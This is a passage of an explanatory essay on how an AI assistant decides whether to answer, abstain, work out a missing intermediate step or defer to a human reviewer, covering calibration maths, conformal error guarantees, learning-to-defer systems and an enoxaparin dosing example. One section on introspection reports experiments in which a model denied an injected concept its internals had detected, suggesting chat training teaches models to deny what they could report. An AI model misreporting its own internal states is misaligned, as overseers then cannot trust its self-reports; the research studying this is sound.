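Suppose the assistant is 90% confident and well calibrated, so the odds of being right are 9 to 1. In LLaMA 2 7B, the odds of an error were about 1.34 times as high when the bridge wasn't found. Applying that ratio lowers the assistant's odds of being right to 6.7 to 1, or a probability of 87%. This changes the decision only if L is between about 6.7 and 9. If L is lower, the assistant should answer even when the bridge isn't found, and if L is higher, it should already have abstained at 90% confidence.

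Finding the bridge also changes the probability only slightly, raising it to about 92.5% and the odds to 12.3. This can change the decision from abstaining to answering if L is between 9 and 12.3. Searching for the bridge is therefore useful for a 90% answer only if L is between 6.7 and 12.3.

Within that range, withholding every answer without a readable bridge is worth more than answering everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, this rule left 504 right answers and 41 wrong ones. With L at 8, answering everything is worth 900 − 800 = 100, and the rule is worth 504 − 328 = 176. But with L at 2, answering everything is worth 700 and the rule is worth 422.

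A stronger signal would affect many more decisions. If a signal is ten times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one, it cuts the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 0.9, and the probability from 90% to about 47%. This changes the decision for any L between 0.9 and 9. In general, a signal that is k times as likely with wrong answers as with right ones changes the decision when L is between the original odds and those odds divided by k.

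The factor of ten has to hold among answers that the model already gives with 90% confidence. A probe that mostly duplicates the information in the model's confidence would fall far short of ten on those answers.

### When 81% accuracy is worth the refusals

The three-feature classifier described earlier raised Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered from 62% to 81%, but it withheld about 1,330 right answers along with about 1,980 wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, withholding these answers is better than answering everything only if L is more than about 0.67 (1,330/1,980). In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, answering everything would score higher.

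Even when L is above 0.67, a different cut-off may be better. The published coverage and accuracy figures for the classifier imply these choices:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Best of the options compared | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Answer everything | 100% | 62% |
| 0.36 to 0.69 | Answer if the estimate is at least 30% | 90% | 66% |
| 0.69 to 1.05 | Answer if the estimate is at least 50% | 64% | 76% |
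| 1.05 to 1.4 | Answer if the estimate is at least 60% | 53% | 81% |
| 1.4 to 6.5 | Answer if the estimate is at least 70% | 43% | 87% |
| Above 6.5 | Abstain on everything | 0% | – |

The result with 81% accuracy is the best choice only in a narrow range of L. For the highest values of L, a cut-off above 70% would probably be better than abstaining on everything.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how often the weakest answers are wrong. A tenth of all the questions got answers with estimates between 60% and 70%, and only about 59% of those answers were right, compared with 81% overall. A cost rule excludes such answers if L is 2, but a rule that sets only a maximum average error rate can allow them because higher accuracy on easier questions offsets their errors.

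### Working out the step

An assistant that cannot find Texas in the model's hidden states can have the model write down which state Dallas is in, or look it up, and then answer. Suppose this costs c, in the same units as L, and leaves an answer with probability q of being right. Its expected value is

q − (1 − q)L − c

Working out the step is better than answering at once when (q − p)(1 + L) > c, and better than abstaining when q − (1 − q)L > c.

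For example, suppose that working out the step raises the chance of being right to 95% but lowers the payoff by a tenth of the value of a right answer. If a missing bridge has lowered that chance to 87%, working out the step is better than answering at once when L is above about 0.25, and better than abstaining when L is below 17. If the assistant could only answer or abstain, it would abstain whenever L exceeded 6.7. With the third option, it should work out the step instead when L is between 6.7 and 17.

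The internal reading also becomes more useful. If the search finds the bridge, the answer is already 92.5% likely to be right, so working out the step is worthwhile only when L is above 3. When L is between 0.25 and 3, the assistant should answer at once if it finds the bridge and work out the step if it doesn't. Values in this range are ordinary for everyday questions, so a signal too weak to justify abstaining may still be good enough for deciding when to work out the step.

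If the extra work of writing out the step offsets only a hundredth of the value of a right answer, it is worthwhile whether or not a search of the hidden states finds the bridge. The assistant should then always write out the step, without searching first. The extra work may often be this small, since writing one sentence takes far less computation than generating the thousands of descriptions in a full Patchscopes search.

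The assistant can still abstain after working out the step, which makes the extra work more valuable when errors carry a large penalty. Suppose L is 20 and the new answer is 99% certain for 80% of questions and 79% certain for the rest, which again averages 95%. After subtracting 0.1 for the extra work, always giving the new answer would be worth −0.15 per question, while giving it only when it is 99% certain would be worth about 0.53.

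### When a retry does not help

A second attempt can also spoil a right answer. If it corrects a share s of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones, the new accuracy is

q = p + (1 − p)s − pb

q exceeds p only if s/b is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that the first answer was right. At 90% confidence, the retry must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A retry that corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones would raise accuracy only from 90% to 90.5%. If a strong warning signal had lowered confidence in the first answer to 47%, the same retry would raise accuracy from 47% to 71%.

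This helps explain why asking a model to revise its maths solutions made it less accurate in the earlier experiments. Writing out the steps of a two-hop question from the start seems safer, because it made GPT-4o much more accurate on SOCRATES and lost almost none of its right answers. But SOCRATES counted only questions where the model could recall both facts. If a model has learned that Dallas is in Oklahoma, writing out the steps will produce a well-explained wrong answer, and only a lookup can correct it.

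A lookup can fail too. In *RASER*, Li, Yan and Käfer (2026) tested six language models on multi-hop questions with access to a collection of documents. They compared searching once and then answering with three more elaborate methods that look for intermediate facts and search again. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the single search was enough for 53% of the questions. At least one of the elaborate methods clearly helped on 14%, none helped on another 14%, and the benefit was small or unclear for the rest. For Llama 3 8B, an elaborate method helped on 37% and none helped on 26%.

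Across the six models, between 14% and 27% of the questions were not solved by any method. Further searches of the same kind are wasted on these questions, so the assistant should either try a different source or abstain.

A model may also find the right document and ignore it. Li and colleagues changed the correct answers in the retrieved passages to plausible false ones and reran 200 questions. GPT-OSS-120B still gave the original answer 38% of the time, compared with 9% for Llama 3 8B. Ignoring the document helped in this test because the original answer was right, but the same behavior would preserve an outdated answer.

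### Choosing which questions deserve more work

RASER is a system that decides which questions need methods that use more computation. It first runs a single search and has the model draft an answer. A small classifier then decides what to do next based on six features, such as the length of the draft and how closely the best document matches the question, without calling the language model again.

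One question asks for the spouse of the author of *Young Man Luther*. The bridge is Erik Erikson, but the first search did not find him, and the model replied "I don't know". RASER could then choose PRUNE, which has the model suggest up to two possible bridges and searches again for each, or a slower method that searches for up to three rounds.

RASER chooses a method by predicting the F1 score of each method's answer and subtracting 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens (word-pieces) the method processes. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer.

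| Method | Predicted F1 | Average tokens | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | −0.04 | 1,222 | −0.16 |
| PRUNE | 0.33 | 3,819 | −0.05 |
| Up to three rounds of searching | 0.36 | 4,315 | −0.07 |

PRUNE has the best score, and it led to the correct answer, Joan Erikson. It is also a better choice than abstaining, which scores 0, even though all three scores are negative. PRUNE's score includes the 1,222 tokens of the first search, which the assistant has already used by the time it decides whether to abstain. PRUNE builds on that search and needs about 2,600 more tokens. Counting only those, its score is +0.07.

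RASER never selects abstention, although the language model can output "I don't know." A completely wrong answer gets an F1 score of 0 rather than a negative score, so RASER in effect sets L to 0. A developer could adapt RASER to higher values of L by predicting each method's chance of giving a right answer and applying the formula for working out the step.

RASER uses much less computation than always running PRUNE, but it loses part of PRUNE's improvement over a single search. On MuSiQue, a set of questions designed to resist shortcuts, GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.488 after one search and 0.528 when it always used PRUNE. The version of RASER that chooses among all three methods reached 0.510 with less than half of PRUNE's tokens. A simpler version, which chooses only between stopping and PRUNE, fell much further short of PRUNE with Mistral's model, scoring 0.306 compared with 0.283 for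 one search and 0.397 for always using PRUNE. The paper states that this version always stays within 0.026 of PRUNE, but its own results show a gap of 0.091 here. Each score comes from only 200 to 500 questions, so small differences may be noise.

The classifier's most important features were how well the best document matched the question and how far it stood out from the others. Wording typical of a multi-hop question hardly mattered. Evidently, knowing whether the first search found clear evidence is more useful than knowing that a question has a bridge. Li and colleagues did not give RASER hidden-state information, so it is unknown whether detecting a missing bridge would improve its choices.

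An assistant can also decide whether to answer before it attempts the problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger model. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B made the right choice on 87.8% of maths problems. Each decision took about 151 tokens, which is much less computation than solving the problem several times to see whether the answers agree. But the study counted a maths problem as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded, so the solvable problems could include some that the model usually gets wrong. An assistant that gives only one answer needs an estimate of the chance that this answer is right.

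### Combining confidence with an internal signal

A missing bridge and a low output probability may both be signs of the same weak memory. Multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each would then count one piece of evidence twice. The simplest remedy is to train a logistic regression on labelled answers with all the signals as inputs:

log-odds of an error = a + b₁u + b₂v + b₃m

In this formula, u is a measure of the model's uncertainty, v is the score from an error probe, and m is 1 if the bridge is missing and 0 if it is not. Training weights each signal by how much it adds to the others. If m were the only input, its weight would be about 0.6 based on the LLaMA 2 7B figures, meaning the odds of an error are 1.8 times as high when the bridge is missing as when it is readable. If u and v already capture most of the same information, the weight of m will be closer to zero.

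Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested a regression of this kind without the bridge term. One of their uncertainty measures was *semantic entropy*. To calculate it, they had the model answer the same question several times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. It is zero if every answer means the same thing.

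Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Many of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to trivia questions had zero semantic entropy, so no cut-off could separate them from equally consistent right answers. A probe on the hidden states gave these answers different scores, often assigning a higher risk to the wrong ones.

Which signal worked better alone depended on the model. On the trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, at 0.88 compared with 0.81. The two signals were only moderately correlated, and combining them usually gave a better risk-coverage curve than using uncertainty alone. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate could not be brought below 15% using uncertainty alone unless the model abstained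 on almost every question. The combined scores made this possible with fewer abstentions.

The main exception was a harder set of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its error targets. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the questions had short answers. The researchers trained the combined score on the same data as the probe, which slightly inflates the results.

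Adding signals does not always help. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, combined several confidence scores based on model outputs and raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average. The combination never met an error target that all the individual scores had missed. These scores probably shared more information with each other than an uncertainty measure shares with a probe.

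A probe alone can also be a poor way to decide which questions a model should answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used several scores to keep Qwen3-4B's error rate below 10% on school science questions. The system could answer 85% of the questions using the output probability, but only 5% using a probe trained to predict correctness. Developers should therefore compare risk-coverage curves for their own model and questions before choosing which signals to use.

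### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

A developer who picks a cut-off because it gave a 10% error rate in a test may have been lucky. *Conformal* methods and related techniques use labelled questions to set a cut-off and come with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model and any score, under certain conditions. To guarantee a maximum error rate, a typical procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum error rate α, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
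2. Have the model answer labelled questions that played no part in training the score.
3. For a possible cut-off, count the n answers that the system would give and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate b that is still plausible given those results.
5. Use the most permissive cut-off for which b is no higher than α.

Geifman and El-Yaniv find b by solving

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

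where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. With no errors it reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% therefore needs at least 29 answers without a mistake. For an error rate below 1%, the number rises to 299.

Testing many cut-offs on the same questions makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the procedure has to correct for this. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of cut-offs they test. Kotte starts with the strictest cut-off, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure. Salem and colleagues instead checked 100 cut-offs and kept the most permissive one that passed. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, although the procedure was meant to limit this to 5% of trials. They attribute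 the excess to the small number of labelled questions, but the repeated testing probably contributed.

A guarantee can require a lot of abstention. If a model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, even a perfect selector that withholds only wrong answers has to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. To get from a 10% error rate to 5%, for example, it must withhold at least 5.3%. Real selectors need more, and some can't reach the target at all. Abstaining whenever the bridge is missing, for example, would get LLaMA 2 7B only to 7.5%.

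Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and error-rate limit, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and limits of up to 20%. The best of three methods could guarantee an error rate within the limit for only 80 combinations, mostly because the models were wrong too often to begin with. None of those 80 exceeded its limit on new questions.

Other conformal methods guarantee how many questions the system answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, set a cut-off for a chosen coverage and then estimate accuracy from

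accuracy when answering = (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / coverage

If a model is right half the time, and the system answers only half the questions but keeps three quarters of the right answers, then 75% of the answers it gives are correct. One method ranks answers by the model's confidence, adjusted according to how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the hidden state. It doesn't require knowing the bridge. Its accuracy when answering averaged 75.0% across six datasets, higher than the other methods tested.

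The guarantee of coverage is sound, but the guarantee of accuracy is weaker than it appears. The calculation treats the model's accuracy on the labelled questions as its true accuracy, and the two can differ noticeably when the sample is small. The developer also chooses the coverage and gets the accuracy that results, so a developer who needs at most 5% errors has to search for a coverage that meets that limit.

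### Where the guarantee fails

These guarantees hold only if the labelled questions are a fair sample of the questions users will ask, and if the model and its settings stay the same. They also apply only to the average over all questions, so an assistant could meet a 10% target overall and still be wrong about most capitals that are not the country's best-known city.

A modest change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues set a cut-off using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set where half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. They had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, which might have exaggerated the problem. When they used a different model to judge difficulty, the error rate still exceeded the limit in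 31% to 39% of trials.

Setting a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty eliminated these failures for Qwen and Llama in the original test and reduced them to 11% for Gemma. An assistant could similarly use different cut-offs for famous and obscure subjects, since models make different kinds of errors on them. However, separate cut-offs lead to more abstention. When Salem and colleagues required their guarantee to hold for every group at once, the share of questions that Qwen answered fell from 85% to 48%, even without a change in the mix of questions.

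Larger changes are worse. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from one collection of trivia questions to a harder one. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusted the cut-off as feedback arrived also missed the target in 14. The models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong, so they could have met the target only by abstaining very often.

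A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 transfers, but it required the right answer to every question, including those on which it abstained. Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on the answers it gives can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary changes unless it never answers. Developers should also check whether the answers their assistant withheld would have been right.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same, because ordinary changes in how a company runs a model also alter its output probabilities. One example is a change in *temperature*, the number by which the model divides each word-piece's score before converting the scores into probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two word-pieces. If "Austin" is four times as probable as the only serious alternative, it becomes 16 times as probable, and its probability rises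 from 80% to 94%. The answer would then pass a 90% cut-off even though the model has learned nothing new.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of temperature and of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They studied systems that return a list of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Their figures therefore do not directly measure abstention, but the lists depend on the same kind of cut-off. In one test with eight small models, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the cut-off, and 63.9% of the time on average when they differed. Using the strictest cut-off from all the settings a company might use restores the guarantee, but it makes the lists longer or,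 for an assistant, leads to more abstention.

Changing the prompt can also make a cut-off unreliable. Salem and colleagues chose a cut-off for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among the questions it answered rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new cut-off lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions. An assistant that answers some questions directly and works out the missing step in others should therefore have a separate cut-off for each kind of answer, chosen from labelled examples of that kind.

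## Telling the user and handing over to a person

An assistant can use a cut-off to decide whether an answer is good enough to give, but it also has to decide how to present the answer. Instead of refusing, it can add a probability, explain where the answer came from, or give only the part it can support. The best choice depends mostly on what the user can do about the doubt.

### Four ways to word an answer

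Almost any wording would do in the Dallas example, so a medical dose is a better test. Suppose a nurse asks how much enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to give an 80-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has a blood clot. The usual dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. The kidneys clear the drug, so the US label reduces this to once a day if creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute. Estimating her clearance is the intermediate step. A model could skip it and go straight from her weight to "70 mg twice a day", which is right for most patients of that size.

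| Type of answer | Dallas | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Austin." | "70 mg twice a day." |
| With a probability | "Austin. I'm about 95% sure." | "70 mg twice a day. I'm about 90% sure." |
| Marked as recalled | "Austin. That's from memory." | "The usual dose is 70 mg twice a day. I haven't worked out her kidney function, which could change that." |
| Partial | "It's the capital of Texas." | "Each injection is 70 mg. Whether she needs one or two a day depends on her kidney function." |

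Giving only the answer is best for the Dallas question, because the answer is right and the user needs nothing else. For the dose question, doing so could lead to a doubled dose of a drug that causes bleeding, and the nurse would have no reason to check.

A stated probability is truthful only if it matches how often the model is right, and models usually need training to achieve this. Even then, the nurse can't tell from the number whether the doubt is about the drug, the weight or the schedule. Probabilities are more useful when someone has to make a decision that depends on them, such as whether to look up an answer.

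Marking an answer as recalled adds little in the Dallas example, and "from memory" may mislead, since the model may have gone through Texas internally. "I haven't looked it up" is safer because the conversation record shows whether it is true. The dose version is useful because the user learns what to check.

The partial answer about Dallas is true but useless to someone who wanted the city's name. For the dose, the partial answer is probably the best of the four, since each injection should be 70 mg on either schedule. A hurried reader might still assume the usual two injections, so the assistant should put the open question first.

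All this assumes that the assistant can't work out the step. If the patient's record includes a blood creatinine level, it can use a standard formula:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

The factor of 0.85 applies to women. With a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL, the result is 27.5, so the label's dose is 70 mg once a day. Leaving out the 0.85 gives 32.4, which leads to the wrong schedule. The nurse can catch this mistake if the calculation is written out, but not from any of the four wordings above.

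Wording affects how people use an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. So a hedge can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but the study doesn't show whether this would still be true after they had seen hundreds of hedges.

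### Can a model report its own missing step?

Anyone can check the statement "I haven't calculated her kidney function" against the conversation. But "I didn't use Texas to get to Austin" is about the model's internal computation, and a model would need some access to its own hidden states to make statements like that reliably.

Lindsey (2026) tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding the internal pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's hidden states and asking whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026), Claude Opus detected about one in five added patterns and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without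 one.

On those figures, a report of an injected concept is good evidence of an injection, but a report of nothing unusual is weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contained an injection, 44% of the trials with nothing reported would still contain one (0.8/(0.8 + 1)). A model's report that it did not use a step is also a report of finding nothing. The comparison is loose, since an injected concept is foreign to the conversation and Texas is not, but it gives little reason to trust a report that a step was not used.

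A model's denial can contradict its internals. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied that a concept had been injected, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In other experiments, suppressing the hidden-state directions that lead a model to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. Chat training may therefore teach models to deny things they could report.

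Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for a convincing test. The model must not be able to pass by using clues in its input text, and passing must require it to represent its own internal state, beyond doing the task well. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models had learned to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, but classifiers given only the input text did equally well. In the other, models had detected tampering with their hidden states but could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

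Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a standard that suits this problem well. A model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they asked models about their own temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are, the models could seem to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this standard. A model might infer that its temperature is high because its text is erratic, as any reader could.

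A model's report that it used Texas as an intermediate step would probably fail this standard too. When asked how it got to "Austin", a model can generate the explanation that Dallas is in Texas, but another model could generate it without access to the first one's hidden states. A fair test would use questions where interventions have already shown whether the model relied on the intermediate step, then compare its reports with the guesses of an outsider who sees only the text.

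*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Other explanations accounted for much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are the leading companies' own models. Outsiders can't examine those in the same way, so Shiller argues that it is up to researchers with access to show that they are different.

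Models may report some intermediate steps better than others. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and a model that holds Texas there may be better able to mention it. But Sonnet 4.5's line breaks suggest that information outside this memory can also shape a model's output.

For now, an outside monitor has to supply any report about the assistant's hidden states. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes such monitors from models trained to explain themselves. Its author is optimistic about training models to do this but considers the approach early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a trained copy of the model to produce text descriptions, so these count as an outside reading.

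The monitor can show only that a check did not find the step, not that the model skipped it. Most users could do nothing with that information, and it might alarm them for no reason, since such checks often fail to find the step even when the answer is right. The assistant can instead recheck its answer when the monitor flags it, then tell the user something about the task itself, such as that it has not calculated the patient's kidney function.

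### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A revision in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

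Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more specific about medication dosages and expressing uncertainty. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) used wrong dosages as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm. The February 2025 version had a section called "Express uncertainty". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this section as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. Users and developers can override a guideline without saying so, for example by building a product that has room only for one-word answers.

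That section also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but the cut-off for abstaining depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which a ranking does not show.

The current Model Spec also limits what an assistant should do on the user's behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads it to mean that the model should warn people about things they may have overlooked and then let them decide. In the dose example, the assistant would raise the patient's kidney function and leave the decision to the nurse. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

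A confident answer with a missing step is one of the hard cases for a rule about admitting uncertainty, because the rule works only if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. A model that gives "70 mg twice a day" a 99% probability can follow the rule perfectly and still give the wrong dose. Models also don't always follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reports compliance with the whole Spec in the mid-to-high 80s (per cent) for OpenAI's later GPT-5 models.

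### How a system learns to defer

Sometimes the assistant should pass the question to someone who can settle it. That decision should depend on the person's chance of error as well as the model's, whereas an ordinary abstention rule uses only the model's. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of error on two questions, one about a drug interaction and one about an obscure architect's birthplace. A hospital pharmacist might be wrong 3% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, so only the first is worth handing to the pharmacist.

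*Learning to defer* takes the person's errors into account. The system makes three estimates for each question: the chance e₁ that the model is wrong, the chance e₂ that the person is wrong, and the cost β of asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferring as α if the person is wrong, plus β in every case. If a model's error costs 1, the system should therefore defer when

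e₁ > αe₂ + β

When α is 1, this is the same as the earlier rule for working out a step, except that a person works it out. For the drug interaction, e₁ is 0.30 and e₂ is 0.03, so the assistant should ask the pharmacist unless asking is more than 27% as bad as making an error.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer and tested it with three types of simulated decision-maker. It compared this method with a system that handed cases over without learning what the decision-maker was good at. When both handed over the same share of cases, the system that had learned to defer was always more accurate, because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. It also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

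A developer rarely knows e₂ for each question, but may have records of what the person decided in the past. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn from these records alone. Their system has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". For each training example, it tries to minimise

−log p(right answer) − m·log p(defer)

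where m is 1 if the person got that example right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the standard training loss for a classifier. The second rewards deferring on the kinds of question that the person gets right.

After enough training, each output is proportional to a chance of being right. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance and the person has an 80% chance, the outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers to the person, which is correct when asking has no downside. This result assumes that the system is flexible enough to learn all these chances. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several losses of this type can miss a perfect rule even when the system is able to represent one, and develops alternatives.

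An assistant doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, so its developers would more likely leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate program to decide when to defer. They may also have several people it could defer to. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a system to pick one or more experts with different specialties and biases. The system improved accuracy and fairness on a content moderation dataset, though the experts were simulated.

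### A medical system and a robot that asks

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that decides whether to accept an existing AI's verdict on a medical image or defer to clinicians. CoDoC uses the score the AI gives the image and does not need the image itself. It learns when to defer from past cases that include the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

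On records from a UK breast cancer screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process, in which two people read each scan and a third settles disagreements, and it missed no more cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five AI systems tested. The clinicians had made their decisions before CoDoC existed, so the study could not show how they would perform if they saw only the cases that were difficult for the AI, or if they knew the AI's output.

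Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a similar system for robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action above a cut-off, which the researchers set with a conformal method so that the right action stays on the list in, say, 85% of tasks. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks for help if several do.

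If the cut-off were 20% and the model gave the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, the robot would ask which bowl the person meant, because both options are above the cut-off. The system reached its target success rate with 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives the researchers tested. But its guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and the robot would not ask if the model put 95% on the metal bowl.

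Recent work on language models often replaces the person with a stronger model. In a 2026 study of self-assessment, for example, Qwen3-4B learned when to pass maths problems to a stronger one. Good results there may not carry over to human reviewers, because a stronger model doesn't get tired and its cost per question is easy to predict. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the theory to systems that also give advice to the chosen expert, so the system must decide what to include in a hand-over as well as who receives it.

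Agents have more reason to ask the user than models that only answer questions. The October 2025 Model Spec pointed out that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse. If an agent is unsure which of two folders the user wants deleted, it can ask, carry on with the rest of the job, and wait for a reply before deleting either.

### When review makes things worse

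LLaMA 2 7B's figures show how much depends on the reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model was wrong about 100, and 59 of those errors were among the 455 answers without a readable bridge. Suppose the assistant sends all 455 to a person, whose answers replace the model's:

| Reviewer's error rate | Errors in the 455 reviewed answers | Errors in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 59 | 100 |
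| 8% | 36 | 77 |
| 13% | 59 | 100 |
| 20% | 91 | 132 |

A reviewer who is wrong 8% of the time removes 23 errors, doing about 20 reviews for each one removed. A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time adds 32 errors.

The two reviewers could be the same person. At three minutes per answer, 455 reviews take nearly 23 hours. Finishing them in an eight-hour day leaves about a minute for each, and the reviewer could easily make more mistakes. Reviewing only 160 of them at three minutes each would be better. If the assistant picked those 160 at random, about 92 errors would remain in the 1,000 answers. If it could pick 160 on which the model was wrong 30% of the time, only about 65 would remain, fewer than if a rested reviewer had checked all 455.

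The assistant should therefore treat the reviewer's time as limited and send the questions where review is expected to prevent the most harm. One way is to raise β in the deferral rule as the queue grows, so that only the more valuable questions reach the reviewer. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) builds control over each expert's workload into training.

People also learn to ignore warnings when they see too many. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their prescribing software. Many overrides were probably justified, because such alerts often don't apply to the patient. But a clinician who has dismissed 50 irrelevant alerts may also dismiss the one about enoxaparin. Users could likewise start ignoring an assistant's warnings if it marks every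 answer as unchecked.

### What to hand over

A reviewer who receives only "low confidence, please check" has to start from the beginning. A useful hand-over contains the question, the tentative answer, the doubtful step and whatever would settle it. If the patient's creatinine result is a month old, the assistant could send the pharmacist this:

- Question: How much enoxaparin for a blood clot in a woman aged 80 who weighs 70 kg?
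- Tentative answer: 70 mg once a day.
- Doubtful step: Her creatinine clearance comes to 27.5, just under the limit of 30, but the blood test is from last month.
- What would settle it: A new creatinine test. At 1.65 mg/dL or below, the usual twice-daily dose would apply.

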